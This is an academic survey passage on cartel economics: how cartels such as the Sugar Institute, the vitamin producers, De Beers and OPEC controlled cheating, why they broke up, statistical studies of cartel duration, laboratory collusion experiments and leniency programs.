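The Sugar Institute, an association of fourteen firms that refined nearly all American cane sugar, left a rare record of a cartel's weekly business. It operated from the end of 1927 until 1936, and David Genesove and Wallace Mullin studied detailed notes of its meetings in a 2001 paper. Its members agreed to standardise their terms of sale and give no secret discounts, so that any price cut would be visible to the others. The Institute did not fix prices or output.

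Members cheated, and the others often found out, but they rarely retaliated in full. Members used the meetings to decide whether a suspicious sale had broken the rules, to adapt the rules to unforeseen cases, and to explain in advance actions that might look like cheating. When they retaliated, their response was limited.

This differs from Friedman's model, in which a single breach ends cooperation for good. It fits the vitamin B5 producers' tolerance of small excesses much better than his model does. Members of a group who can talk to each other can treat a minor breach as minor. But the Institute's experience does not show that the threat of a general price war was unnecessary, because a threat that works leaves little trace in the minutes.

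### What prosecution records leave out

Cartel members give evidence partly to reduce their own penalties, and the European Commission warns that their statements should be treated with caution. Rhône-Poulenc, which escaped any European fine for vitamins A and E by confessing first, said it had withdrawn from those cartels in December 1997, but its executives were meeting Roche's again by mid-January. For more than a year, managers exchanged monthly sales figures from their homes. Roche gave the Commission many budget tables but almost no notes of meetings, although its staff must have attended hundreds.

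Prosecutors also do not need to measure how well a cartel worked. Merck argued that it had never restricted its vitamin C production or followed the agreed prices, and Daiichi made a similar claim about part of its conduct in vitamin B5. The Commission answered that a member that ignores the agreement may be exploiting the cartel for its own benefit, and that this need not reduce its fine. This made sense for deciding the fines, but it left open how much the members cheated.

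The price figures are just as hard to interpret. Vitamin B6 rose from 51 to almost 80 marks per kilogram in the year after the cartel began, but two producers had just left the market and Daiichi had closed its old plant before the new one was ready. Vitamin E prices jumped after the fire at Rhône-Poulenc. Cartels also tend to form after prices have fallen, as Levenstein and Suslow point out, so a rise from the previous year may be a recovery that would have happened without the cartel.

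A more basic problem is that the records cover only cartels that prosecutors caught. Levenstein and Suslow say that nobody knows whether these resemble the ones that escape. Their statistical study covers only cartels that left enough evidence for a conviction. A cartel with annual budgets, monthly tables and an outside auditor leaves far more evidence than three rivals who reach a vague understanding over dinner and abandon it six months later.

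Four of the vitamin cartels might never have come to light without the longer-lived cartels in other vitamins. The cartels in vitamin B1, vitamin B6, biotin and folic acid had all broken up by about 1994. Roche's and BASF's first confessions to the Commission covered only the products that American prosecutors had already charged, which did not include these four. Details emerged later in the investigation, and the Commission imposed no fines for them because too much time had passed.

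The records are therefore better evidence of how a cartel can control cheating than of how often cartels succeed. The vitamin and lysine producers could control cheating while they trusted each other's sales figures, or could check them against a source the cheat did not control, and while members that had oversold were willing to give the excess back. Entry broke up a cartel when outsiders expanded faster than the members could agree on who should give up sales to them.

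## Long histories: De Beers, Saudi Arabia and OPEC

When a vitamin producer sold too much, the others made it give the excess back. In diamonds and oil, one large supplier has more often acted as the swing producer, selling less itself to make room for the excess.

The role is expensive. Suppose three of the original four sellers each sell 2.8 units instead of 2.5. The fourth can keep the price at 14 by cutting its own sales to 1.6, but its profit falls from 25 to 16 while each of the others earns 28. Each seller would also earn 16 if all four abandoned the agreement and chose their own quantities. The other three can therefore expect the fourth to keep cutting its sales up to this point, but if they sell any more, it does better by letting the agreement collapse.

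### De Beers and the single channel

Cecil Rhodes founded De Beers in South Africa in 1888, and within a few years it controlled about 90 per cent of the world's diamond production. Prospectors then found diamonds in other countries, and De Beers could not buy every mine, so from the 1930s it controlled sales instead. Producers in several countries agreed to sell their rough diamonds only through its Central Selling Organisation in London. About ten times a year, the organisation offered mixed boxes of stones at fixed prices to a list of approved buyers. Buyers had to accept or refuse a whole box, and those who refused too often could lose their place on the list.

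Producers that sold only to De Beers had little opportunity for the secret price cuts that worried Stigler. They had no other customers to offer a discount to, so they could cheat only by smuggling stones to outside buyers.

In return, De Beers had to absorb the surplus whenever demand fell. During the Depression it closed its own mines, and its production dropped from about 2.2 million carats in 1930 to 14,000 in 1933. In the early 1980s, after a speculative boom in diamonds ended, its annual sales fell from $2.7 billion to less than $1.3 billion in two years. De Beers kept buying from other producers, and by 1984 it held unsold stones worth nearly $2 billion.

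A cartel can also use its stockpile to punish a member that leaves. In 1981 Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, announced it would stop selling through De Beers. It was the leading supplier of industrial diamonds, the cheap stones that manufacturers use for cutting and grinding. Within months, about a million carats of similar stones reached the market, and the price fell from $3 a carat to less than $1.80. Zaire returned to De Beers in 1983 on worse terms. Most people in the trade assumed De Beers had released the stones to punish Zaire, but nobody proved it, and the recession was also depressing prices.

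Punishing Zaire cost De Beers little, because cheap industrial stones made up a small part of its income. Russia was much harder to punish. It produced valuable gems and had a large stockpile of its own, so a price war would have reduced the value of everything De Beers held. When Russian sellers released stones outside their contract in the 1990s, De Beers mostly negotiated.

Australia's Argyle mine stopped selling through De Beers in 1996 and never returned. It produced more than a third of the world's diamonds by weight, though a much smaller share by value, and it could sell directly to Indian cutting firms that specialised in small stones. New Canadian mines then began selling most of their diamonds outside De Beers too.

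By 1998 De Beers's stockpile had grown to about $4.8 billion, while its share of world sales had fallen from more than 80 per cent to around two-thirds. The company was paying to support the price for producers that no longer held back their own supply. In 2000 it announced that it would run down the stockpile, stop acting as the buyer of last resort and concentrate on marketing its own diamonds.

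### Saudi Arabia gives way, then floods the market

Five oil-exporting countries founded OPEC in 1960, but it set no production quotas until 1982. By then, the high prices that followed the Iranian revolution had reduced demand and encouraged drilling in places such as the North Sea and Mexico. Saudi Arabia tried to hold the price by cutting its own output. The last column of the table below multiplies production by the average price of Brent, the North Sea oil used as an international benchmark.

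| Year | Saudi output, million barrels a day | Average Brent price, dollars a barrel | Value of a year's output, billion dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 9.8 | 36 | 129 |
| 1982 | 6.5 | 33 | 78 |
| 1983 | 5.1 | 30 | 55 |
| 1984 | 4.7 | 29 | 49 |
| 1985 | 3.4 | 28 | 34 |
| 1986 | 4.9 | 14 | 26 |

Other OPEC members sold more than their quotas or offered hidden discounts, and producers outside OPEC kept expanding. The price was falling even though Saudi Arabia had cut its production by three-quarters. In the summer of 1985, Saudi output fell to about 2.2 million barrels a day, less than Britain was pumping from the North Sea.

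Saudi Arabia then stopped defending the price. In late 1985 it began offering refiners contracts that tied the price of crude to what their petrol and other products sold for, which guaranteed the refiners a profit. Saudi sales recovered quickly, and in July 1986 oil briefly sold for less than $10 a barrel. That December, OPEC's members agreed on new quotas and a target price of $18.

The price war led the other members to negotiate, but Saudi Arabia earned less from oil in 1986 than in 1985 despite producing over 40 per cent more. The new target price was also about a third below the 1985 price. Many producers outside OPEC stayed in business because a North Sea platform is expensive to build but relatively cheap to run, so its owner will keep pumping at prices too low to justify building it.

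### Shale oil and the later price wars

Shale oil gave OPEC a different kind of outside competitor. American companies learned to extract oil from dense rock by drilling horizontally and fracturing it with high-pressure fluid. US crude output rose from about 5 million barrels a day in 2008 to 8.8 million in 2014. A company can drill a shale well within weeks, and most wells lose more than half their output in the first year. Producers therefore have to keep drilling to maintain supply, but they can stop when the price falls and start again when it recovers.

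Brent fell from $115 in June 2014 to below $80 by late November, when OPEC decided not to cut production. Saudi officials argued that a cut would merely protect higher-cost producers. Saudi Arabia raised its own output, and Brent dropped below $28 in January 2016. The number of rigs drilling for oil in the United States fell by about 80 per cent, but production fell by only about a tenth from its 2015 peak, partly because companies had learned to get more oil from each well.

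Saudi Arabia ran a budget deficit of nearly $100 billion in 2015. In late 2016, OPEC agreed to cut output by 1.2 million barrels a day, and Russia and ten other countries promised a further cut of nearly 0.6 million. This larger group became known as OPEC+. As the price recovered, so did shale drilling, and by early 2020 the United States was producing about 13 million barrels a day. The price war had driven some supply out of the market but had not kept it from returning.

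In March 2020 the dispute was between members of the group. The pandemic was destroying demand for oil, so Saudi Arabia wanted deeper output cuts, but Russia refused. Saudi Arabia then slashed its prices and raised output from under 10 million barrels a day to nearly 12 million. Brent fell from about $50 to below $20 by late April, although the pandemic would have caused a severe slump even without a price war. On 12 April, Russia and the other members agreed to cut output by 9.7 million barrels a day, far more than Saudi Arabia had asked for in March.

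The threat to flood the market worked fastest in 2020, when its main target could end the price war by signing an agreement. The companies that owned thousands of American wells had no joint representative to sign one, and antitrust law would have been an obstacle if they had tried.

### The dispute over whether OPEC is a cartel

Michael Levi observes in *Is OPEC a Paper Tiger?* that there is remarkably little agreement about whether OPEC is good at what it aims to do. Jeff Colgan argued in *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that OPEC rarely if ever restrains its members' production, and supported this with four tests.

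He first found that countries' production grew at almost the same rate in the five years after they joined OPEC as in the five years before. He then compared members' production with their quotas from 1982 to 2009. OPEC as a whole exceeded its quota in 96 per cent of months, and its nine principal members overproduced by an average of 10 per cent, or 1.8 million barrels a day.

| Member | Share of months over quota, 1982–2009 |
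|---|---|
| Algeria | 100% |
| United Arab Emirates | 96% |
| Kuwait | 90% |
| Saudi Arabia | 82% |
| Venezuela | 77% |
| Iran | 72% |

The size of the overshoot is uncertain. Colgan notes that the economist James Smith put it at only 4 per cent, using ostensibly the same data for a different period. A group could also expect some cheating and set its quotas low to allow for it. Colgan addresses this possibility in a third test, which checks whether production changes when quotas do. Changes in quotas explained less than 2 per cent of the monthly variation in production.

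For the last test, he compared how quickly 42 countries used up their oil reserves between 1980 and 2010. OPEC members extracted about 4 percentage points less of their reserves each year than other countries did. But nearly all of this gap disappeared once he allowed for reserves per head, investment risk and other differences. A country with a small population and a lot of oil has less need to extract it quickly, whether or not it belongs to OPEC.

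Colgan concludes that OPEC members value the prestige of appearing to control the oil market. He finds that they receive more foreign ambassadors than comparable countries. He accepts that OPEC had a large effect in 1973, and that Saudi Arabia may have market power of its own. The Saudi extraction rate was about 1.6 percentage points lower than his model predicted, though the estimate was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

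Colgan's results are consistent with OPEC having more market power than he concludes. Members other than Saudi Arabia produced 6.6 per cent less than the model predicted, which in 2009 amounted to about 2 per cent of the world's oil. Colgan doubts that this could have a major effect on prices, but people can't easily use less oil at short notice. If a 10 per cent price rise reduces consumption by only 1 per cent, withholding 2 per cent of supply raises the price by about 20 per cent until consumers and outside producers adjust. A cut in output that is too small to detect in production data could therefore still be valuable to the members.

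In *Market Power, Production (Mis)Allocation and OPEC*, Asker, Collard-Wexler and De Loecker (2017) looked for evidence of market power in the cost of producing the world's oil between 1970 and 2014. Competitive producers would use the cheapest oil first. If countries with cheap oil hold back, more expensive fields elsewhere make up the difference, and the same quantity of oil costs more to produce. The three economists found substantial waste of this kind and attributed it to OPEC's market power. This waste does not require much cooperation, because Saudi Arabia could cause some of it by limiting its own output.

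The evidence fits a loose group with one dominant producer better than a disciplined cartel or a club with no influence. Colgan's data end before Russia joined the cuts in 2016. The quotas of the following decade had a measurable cost for at least one member, which left because of them.

### Why the United Arab Emirates left

On 28 April 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced that it would leave OPEC and OPEC+ on 1 May, after nearly six decades. Outlook India's *UAE Leaving OPEC Signals Strategic Break With Saudi-Led Oil Order* (2026) puts its capacity at about 4.85 million barrels a day. Rigzone's *OPEC+ Reaffirms Decision to Pause Production Hikes* (2025) lists an official target of 3.411 million for the start of 2026, which would have left about 30 per cent of that capacity idle. Khaleej Times' *UAE's Opec exit signals a decisive move toward production flexibility* (2026) puts capacity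 lower, at about 4 million, and says the country aims to reach 5 million by 2027. It cites an estimate from the Baker Institute, a US research centre, that using the spare capacity could bring in more than $50 billion a year once the expansion was complete.

The country had become a growing member whose quota lagged behind its capacity, much like Readymix in the German cement cartel, though it left openly and Readymix did not. An analyst quoted by Khaleej Times called it one of OPEC's most compliant members, which differs considerably from the record in Colgan's data.

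The Emirates were also hard to punish. Simon Flowers, chairman of the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, pointed out in Drilling Contractor's *UAE announces withdrawal from OPEC* (2026) that they can balance their budget at a much lower oil price than other members can. A Saudi price war would therefore hurt them less than it would hurt the countries that stayed.

Relations with Saudi Arabia had been deteriorating for years, and Flowers saw the quota dispute as a sign of deeper political divisions. The Emirati energy minister denied any quarrel but confirmed that he had not discussed the decision with Saudi Arabia beforehand.

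The Iran war affected the timing and immediate consequences of the Emirates' exit from OPEC. The war began on 28 February with American and Israeli attacks on Iran, which retaliated against its Gulf neighbours. *Объединенные Арабские Эмираты объявили о выходе из ОПЕК* (Внешнеэкономические связи, 2026) cites a Reuters account that the Emirates felt other Arab states had not protected them adequately. But they had demanded a larger quota years before the war. Qatar had left OPEC in 2019, and Angola had left in 2024 after a dispute over its quota.

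The war also hid the effect of the exit on the market. With the Strait of Hormuz nearly closed, Gulf producers could not ship the oil they already had. Gulf News' *5 reasons why UAE's exit from OPEC, OPEC+ is big* (2026) reports that OPEC's output fell by 27 per cent in March, to 20.79 million barrels a day. A large member's departure should lower prices, because traders expect more oil, but Brent rose above $111 on the day of the announcement. Wood Mackenzie expected the exit to make little difference to supply in 2026 and more from 2027.

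Without the Emirates, OPEC's share of world crude production could fall from 35 to 31 per cent, according to American government figures in Times of Oman's *Opec's global crude output share could fall from 35% to 31%* (2026). The remaining members would have to cut their own output by a larger percentage to remove the same amount of oil from the market.

### Iraq, Venezuela and the postponed quotas

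Iraq, OPEC's second-largest producer, was the next to threaten to leave. In June, *Iraq threatens to leave Opec if quota demands not met* (Mahmoud, 2026) reported that the country was demanding a higher quota. The oil ministry denied the same day that the government had raised the issue of withdrawal, according to *Iraq denies plans to leave OPEC, emphasizes production quota reevaluation* (Xinhua, 2026). The war was a more immediate problem than the quota, since it had cut Iraq's exports from about 99.8 million barrels in February to 9.88 million in April.

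Iraq was bargaining over what it could sell after the war. OPEC+ had commissioned its first review of how much each member could produce and planned to use the results as baselines for the 2027 quotas. Libnanews' *OPEC+: the alliance approves the calculation basis, not the new quotas* (2026) explains that members care about their baseline even when they cannot fill their current quota, because if everyone has to cut by the same percentage, a country with a higher baseline is allowed to produce more.

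An American consultancy assessed the production capacity of most of the countries, while Iran supplied its own figures, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«أوبك بلس» يعتمد نتائج مراجعة القدرات الإنتاجية مرجعاً لخطوط الأساس في 2027* (2026). The review put Iraq's capacity at about 4.9 million barrels a day. Iraq called this too low and asked for a quota of 5.9 million, up from its existing target of 4.431 million. Kazakhstan also disputed its assessment.

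On 29 November the group endorsed the assessments as a reference but gave dissatisfied members until the end of March to discuss them with the consultants. Hürriyet Daily News' *OPEC+ delays output decision amid shipping cost concerns* (2026) reports that the group also postponed a decision on output until 6 June 2027. On 30 November, unnamed sources told Reuters that Iraq was considering suspending its membership or leaving, which Iraq denied. In Mint's *Saudi minister says OPEC not 'breaking up'* (2026), the Saudi energy minister said that a country planning to leave would not have asked for more time to review its capacity.

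Pressure also came from outside OPEC. Reuters' *Iraq denies intention to suspend OPEC membership* (2026) reported that American officials had encouraged Iraq's prime minister over the summer to consider leaving, while American oil companies were planning new investments there. Iraq denied that any country had pressured it. The Trump administration was also pushing Venezuela to leave and had prevented it from paying its membership dues. Both countries were still members as of 1 December 2026.

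In September, the seven countries that set output monthly finished reversing a cut of 1.65 million barrels a day, then left their targets unchanged. Most Gulf producers were still pumping well below their targets because of the war, according to Mint's *OPEC+ keeps December oil output unchanged* (2026). A quota that a country cannot reach does not restrain it, so the group's apparent unity in late 2026 is weak evidence that its members would accept real cuts.

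The consultancy Rystad Energy estimates that the world could have an oil surplus of 5 million barrels a day in 2027 even if Gulf supplies recover only partly, according to Business Today's *OPEC+ delays 2027 oil output decision as Iraq challenges production review* (2026). Saudi Arabia would then have to choose again between cutting its own output, persuading the others to cut theirs and starting a price war, while the Emirates would be free to sell as much as they can.

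A dominant member can hold a group together by cutting its own sales, but only while it can afford to cut more than the other members and outsiders add. It can also threaten to flood the market, which works on members that would suffer more than it would and could end the punishment by returning to the agreement. Outsiders weaken both methods if they can expand quickly whenever the price recovers.

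## Statistical samples: how long cartels last and why they end

OPEC has lasted more than six decades, while the vitamin B6 cartel lasted three years. Economists can't learn much from individual histories about how long a typical cartel survives, so they have also collected samples of dozens or hundreds of cartels. Levenstein and Suslow compared nine of these samples in their 2006 survey and later built a larger one of their own.

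| Sample | Cartels | Average duration, years |
|---|---|---|
| International cartels, 1888–1984 | 54 | 7.3 |
| International cartels, 1920–1939 | 71 | 8.3 |
| Legal American export cartels, 1918–1965 | 125 | 5.3 (median) |
| Legal Japanese export cartels, 1967–1972 | 40 | 10 |
| International cartels convicted since 1990 | 81 | 8.1 |

Cartel lifespans vary widely around the averages. Many cartels collapse within a year, about half last less than five years, and between 12 and 37 per cent last more than ten. Cartels are not unusually fragile compared with new firms. About 62 per cent of new American firms between 1963 and 1982 left their industry within five years, and 80 per cent within ten.

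The averages also depend on how researchers count. The 71 cartels from the years between the wars lasted 8.3 years on average, but the 28 that the Second World War did not cut short lasted only 3.7. The second average is lower because it excludes the cartels still running when war broke out, which include many of the most durable. It can also be unclear when a cartel has ended. European steel producers started four cartels between 1926 and 1933, one of which lasted six months and another two months. A researcher could count these as four short cartels or as one long cartel with interruptions. Members of the organic peroxides cartel disagreed about whether their agreement ended around 1992 or went through a difficult period.

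In the older international samples, cheating and disagreement ended between 24 and 59 per cent of cartels, while entry and substitute products ended between 16 and 41 per cent. Wars ended many of the rest. These samples do not separate cheating from disagreement, but detailed case studies do. Across 50 cartels in 19 industries, Levenstein and Suslow found that entry ended just over a third of them and failed bargaining ended about a quarter. Cheating, which Stigler considered the main threat, ended only three.

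### Natural death and death by antitrust

Levenstein and Suslow (2010), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. They classified a cartel's end as "death by antitrust" if the authorities ended it without a member volunteering to confess, and as "natural death" if the members' own decisions or outside competition ended it.

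| What ended the cartel | Cartels | Average duration, years |
|---|---|---|
| *Death by antitrust* | | |
| Investigation that grew out of another case | 13 | 8.8 |
| Customer's complaint | 7 | 4.0 |
| Other sources, including whistleblowers | 29 | 8.2 |
| *Natural death* | | |
| Member's application for amnesty | 17 | 10.3 |
| Growing fringe | 7 | 6.4 |
| Cheating | 6 | 7.7 |
| *Unknown* | 2 | 4.5 |

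An amnesty application counts as a natural death, even though the authorities then shut the cartel down. Levenstein and Suslow reason that a member confesses when it no longer expects to gain from colluding. Shell, for example, reported a wax cartel in March 2005, a month after the members had failed to agree on prices. The table has no separate row for disagreement, so some of the 17 amnesty cases may be failed negotiations.

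The distinction is harder to draw when a firm is already in trouble. After American prosecutors caught Rhône-Poulenc in the vitamins case, it confessed to a cartel in methionine, another feed additive, but not to one in methylglucamine, a chemical used in X-ray imaging. A large rival had refused to join the methionine cartel, which no longer had much effect on prices. The two members of the methylglucamine cartel controlled the whole world market. Prosecutors pressed the firm to confess to something, but profit seems to have influenced which cartel it disclosed.

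### What raises or lowers the risk

Levenstein and Suslow then estimated how a cartel's features affect its hazard rate, the chance that a cartel still operating at the start of a year ends during it. Their model is

λ(t; x) = λ₀(t) × e^(βx)

Here λ₀(t) is the risk common to all cartels of a given age, x is a feature such as having a compensation scheme, and e^β is the hazard ratio, the number by which that feature multiplies the risk. The model is estimated separately for natural deaths and for deaths caused by the authorities. For example, a cartel that the authorities ended in its sixth year counts in the analysis of natural deaths as having survived until then.

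| Feature | Hazard ratio for natural death | Hazard ratio for death by antitrust |
|---|---|---|
| Members have a compensation scheme | 0.14 | not estimated |
| Members have retaliated against a cheat | 4.11 | 0.39 |
| A trade association helps run the cartel | 0.22 | 2.52 |
| Members divide up territories or customers | no clear effect | 0.23 |
| A member earns too little to pay its interest | 3.41 | not estimated |
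| Higher market interest rate | no clear effect | not estimated |
| More members | no clear effect | no clear effect |

About 5 per cent of the cartels died naturally in a typical year. A ratio of 0.14 would reduce a 5 per cent risk to 0.7 per cent, and a ratio of 4.11 would raise it to about 20 per cent. These estimates are imprecise because so few cartels died naturally. By the usual statistical standard, the true effect of a compensation scheme could be anywhere from a 40 to a 97 per cent reduction in risk.

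The market interest rate, which should affect how patient members are, had no clear effect, but the finances of the weakest member did. A firm close to bankruptcy may not survive long enough to collect its share of future profits, so the others cannot deter it by threatening to take those profits away. Stronger members may also prefer to drive it out of business. Only about 4 per cent of the observations involved a member in such poor condition.

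The results for compensation and punishment match what the vitamin producers did. A third of the 81 cartels had a scheme for compensating members that sold too little, and those cartels were much less likely to collapse. Collapse was much more likely among the roughly one-fifth that had actually retaliated against a cheat. This does not mean that a cartel would be safer without the threat of retaliation, since Levenstein and Suslow found that nearly all the cartels relied on that threat.

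The results also do not prove that compensation makes cartels last longer or that retaliation makes them end sooner. Members that already trust each other are more likely to set up a compensation scheme, and members that quarrel are more likely to retaliate. In addition, the data record only whether a cartel ever had a compensation scheme, not when it adopted one. A cartel that lasts longer has more time to adopt a scheme, which makes such schemes look more protective than they are. The same bias should make retaliation look less harmful than it is, so it cannot explain why cartels that retaliated ended sooner.

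Trade associations helped cartels stay together but also left evidence that helped prosecutors find them. The number of members had no clear effect, perhaps because small groups that collude tacitly never appear in the sample and the large groups that do appear often relied on a trade association.

Levenstein and Suslow also write that cartels that acted to keep out competitors were somewhat less likely to break up. However, their estimates suggest that these cartels were more likely to break up, with hazard ratios of around 2, though most are not statistically significant. Cartels take such action when entrants threaten them, so it would be hard to separate the effect of the action from the effect of the threat.

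### What a price war means

A price war can mean that a cartel has collapsed, that its members are fighting over the terms, or that they are enforcing an agreement that still exists. In the cartel for insulated heating pipes, the producer Løgstør rejected terms proposed by ABB, the industry leader. Prices in the main markets then fell by 20 per cent, but the producers kept meeting and the cartel survived. In Green and Porter's theory, a working cartel needs occasional price wars.

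The usual test case for that theory is the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of American railways that carried grain and other freight from Chicago to the Atlantic coast. It was legal, set official rates and gave each railway a share of the traffic. Between 1880 and early 1886 it had three to five members, and the official rate for grain varied between 12.5 and 40 cents per 100 pounds. Ships on the Great Lakes offered a cheaper route, but ice closed it every winter.

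The rate could have changed only because demand or costs did. Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, tested this explanation against one in which the railways switched between collusion and competition. He estimated demand and pricing together, allowing for switches he could not observe directly. Roughly, the method identifies a price war when rates are lower than expected given the season, the volume of traffic and the number of railways. Porter rejected the explanation based on demand and costs alone.

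The table compares his estimates with trade press reports from the time. The figures come from Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*.

| Year | Weeks of collusion, press reports | Weeks of collusion, Porter's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 52 | 52 |
| 1881 | 15 | 26 |
| 1882 | 48 | 41 |
| 1883 | 47 | 52 |
| 1884 | 22 | 33 |
| 1885 | 12 | 26 |
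| 1886 (first 16 weeks) | 7 | 16 |
| Total, out of 328 | 203 | 246 |

Both columns show a cartel that broke down in 1881, recovered for two years and then struggled from 1884, but they differ on how bad the last years were.

Porter's result shows that the railways' conduct changed, but several theories could explain why. Ellison (1994) therefore looked for what set off the price wars. He let the chance of a war in any week depend on whether one was already under way, and allowed for lasting changes in demand that Porter's model had left out. He then compared three possible triggers:

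- an unexpected change in demand, as in Green and Porter's theory
- high demand that the railways expected to fall, as in Rotemberg and Saloner's theory
- an unusually large or small market share for one railway, which might suggest cheating

Ellison found some support for Green and Porter's theory and little for the other two explanations. The weak result for market shares fits their theory well, because in their model price wars start even though nobody cheats.

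Mariuzzo and Walsh measured the surprises more directly. They compared the price traders had agreed to pay for grain to be delivered later in New York with the price it eventually fetched, and found that large gaps between the two preceded the cartel's unstable periods. Unlike Ellison, they estimated that predictable changes in demand affected how far the railways set rates above cost. *Cartel stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886* likewise found that the railways tended to cut their official rates in the weeks before the lakes reopened. Some of what looks like a price war may therefore have been a planned response to competition from ships.

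The railways also differed from the firms in Green and Porter's model. They set prices rather than quantities, and newspapers published statistics on the cartel every week, so the members had more information than the firms in the model do. The price data consist of official rates, which would not reveal secret discounts. A fall in demand could also lead to a price war because a railway was tempted to cheat or the members resumed an argument over shares, not only because they had agreed to start one whenever business was bad.

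Levenstein and Suslow doubt that the committee shows how successful cartels work. It was the least stable cartel in the 19 industries they studied, and its periods of cooperation lasted less than two years on average. They point out that the economist Paul MacAvoy concluded in 1965 that the railway cartels failed because they could not prevent cheating. They think the threat of a price war can help hold a cartel together, but an actual price war is rarely a sign of success.

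Debt may have contributed to the breakdowns of the railway cartel. *The JEC Revisited* compares the railways with the express companies of the same period, whose cartel had no breakdowns. The railways had borrowed heavily, while the express companies were all net lenders. A comparison of two cartels proves little by itself, but it is consistent with the later finding that a cartel is more likely to collapse when a member is in financial distress.

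### The cartels missing from the samples

Like the court records, most of these samples leave out illegal cartels that escaped prosecution. Very short cartels often disappear before anyone investigates, and leaving them out makes the average duration too high, while missing the very successful ones that may never come to light makes it too low. Prosecution also shortens the cartels that are caught, and prosecutors can usually prove only part of a cartel's history.

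Tougher enforcement can make the cartels in a sample look more durable. Joseph Harrington and Myong-Hun Chang showed in a 2008 model that when the risk of conviction rises, the weakest cartels collapse at once. This leaves stronger cartels to be caught, so the average age of discovered cartels rises for a while. Levenstein and Suslow found the same pattern in their data: cartels that ended after 1998 had lasted longer than those that ended between 1995 and 1998.

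Their figures also give a rough idea of how much enforcement shortens a cartel's life. The 81 cartels colluded for 654 years in total, and 30 of them ended naturally, about one for every 22 years of collusion. If cartels ended only naturally, and at the same rate, they would last about 22 years on average instead of eight. This estimate is probably too high because the sample leaves out cartels that fell apart unnoticed, but it suggests that the observed average depends heavily on enforcement.

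Other economists have tried to estimate how many cartels the samples miss. In 1991, Peter Bryant and Woodrow Eckard used the start and end dates of prosecuted American cartels to estimate that a cartel's chance of being caught in a given year was at most 13 to 17 per cent. Peter Ormosi (2014) adapted a method that ecologists use to count wild animals. If few of the firms caught in one period turn up again in later cases, many more have probably gone uncaught. He concluded that European authorities discovered fewer than a fifth of the firms in cartels.

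Ari Hyytinen, Frode Steen and Otto Toivanen (2018) studied Finnish manufacturing between 1951 and 1990, when cartels were legal, so prosecution did not distort their results. Information on whether an industry had a cartel was missing for some years, so they estimated it. They found that cartels rarely ended once they had formed, and that almost every industry had one by the end of the period. These cartels could organise openly, so secret ones would probably be less stable.

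Financial distress threatens a group when a member may not survive to share future gains. Disagreement and entry threaten it when circumstances change faster than members can revise their terms. An outside authority shortens the group's life only if it can discover the agreement and end it.

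## Experiments with people, and leniency for the first to confess

Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of undetected cartels because economists can watch every group of sellers from the start, including those that never manage to collude. Economists can also change one condition at a time. The sellers are usually students playing for small sums, so the results are better evidence of what makes collusion easier than of how high a real cartel's prices would be.

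### Numbers and talk

In *Two are Few and Four are Many*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001) ran markets in which two to five participants repeatedly chose how much to sell without talking to each other. Pairs colluded to some extent, groups of three mostly produced the Nash benchmark output, and groups of four or five never colluded. Long practice seems to help only the smallest groups collude. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth got the same result with two sellers as an earlier study, in which sellers slowly became more collusive over 1,200 periods, but none of their four-seller markets became permanently collusive.

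Letting sellers talk to each other changes this. In Fonseca and Normann's *Explicit vs. tacit collusion: The impact of communication in oligopoly experiments* (2012), groups of students played sellers in a market where 300 buyers would each pay up to 100 for one unit. Production cost nothing, and the seller with the lowest price served every buyer. The students set prices in silence for 29 periods. For the next 24, they could exchange typed messages for a minute before each decision.

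| Sellers | Average selling price without talk | Average selling price with talk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 |

Friedman's formula does not predict these prices well. After a fixed number of periods, each period had a 5/6 chance of being followed by another. That probability, about 0.83, serves as the discount factor. Sellers who could have colluded profitably mostly failed to do so until they could talk. Four sellers, for example, need a discount factor of only 0.75 to sustain the monopoly price, but without talk they charged barely more than cost. Eight sellers need 0.875, so they should not have been able to collude at all, but with talk their prices averaged 55. The formula gives the same threshold with or without talk because messages do not change what anyone earns.

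Groups of four sellers gained the most from talking, since pairs already did fairly well without it. This supports the suspicion that small groups are missing from cartel samples because they have less need to meet. Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018) make the same argument in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, with sellers who choose quantities.

The benefits of talking also continued after the talking stopped. Some groups of four talked in the first half of the experiment and lost the chat window in the second. They still averaged 67 in the second half, compared with 6 for groups that had not yet talked. Groups that never talked averaged less than 6 in their second half, so practice alone does not explain the difference. An authority that stops a cartel's meetings may therefore not bring prices down at once.

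### What members need to say

In *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, Cooper and Kühn (2014) investigated which messages help people collude. Pairs of participants played a two-period game. If both charged the high price in the first period, each earned 60, but one who undercut the other could earn 114. In the second period, they could earn 120 each, or punish a breach by settling on a low price that gave each only 30. A player who expected this punishment would earn a total of 180 by cooperating and 144 by cheating.

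Participants changed partners after every game. By the tenth game, still without communication, only 4 per cent chose the high price in the first period. Cooper and Kühn then let different groups communicate in different ways for ten more games.

Some players could only pick proposals from a menu. Collusion rose briefly and then collapsed, even when the menu included punishments, because players tended to propose punishments too mild to make cheating unprofitable. Players who could chat freely before the first period were much better at colluding. Their use of the high price also fell at first, but it recovered to 72 per cent by the last game.

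In the free chat, sending a threat harsh enough to deter cheating lowered a player's probability of cheating by an estimated 40 per cent, and receiving such a threat lowered it by 26 per cent. Promising to behave well lowered the sender's probability by 19 per cent but did not affect the partner's. Players chose what to write, so part of the difference may reflect the kind of person who makes a clear threat.

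A third group, which could also chat between the two periods, colluded the most. In theory, the chance to renegotiate should have ruined collusion, since forgiving a breach earned each player 120 and punishing it only 30. Cheated players did often forgive, and the financial punishments were the weakest of any group that could communicate. Cooper and Kühn's explanation is that victims often and enthusiastically used the chat to reproach the cheats, who disliked being reproached.

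### What amnesty does to a cartel

Conversations that help cartel members collude also give each member something to report. The US Department of Justice started the first leniency program in 1978, but prosecutors kept so much discretion that few firms came forward. In 1993 the department made amnesty automatic for the first firm to report a cartel not already under investigation. Firms could also receive amnesty after an investigation had begun, and the amnesty covered executives who cooperated. The European Commission introduced its own program in 1996 and made the terms more predictable in 2002. The Commission now grants full immunity from fines to the first firm that provides sufficient evidence, and smaller reductions to later ones.

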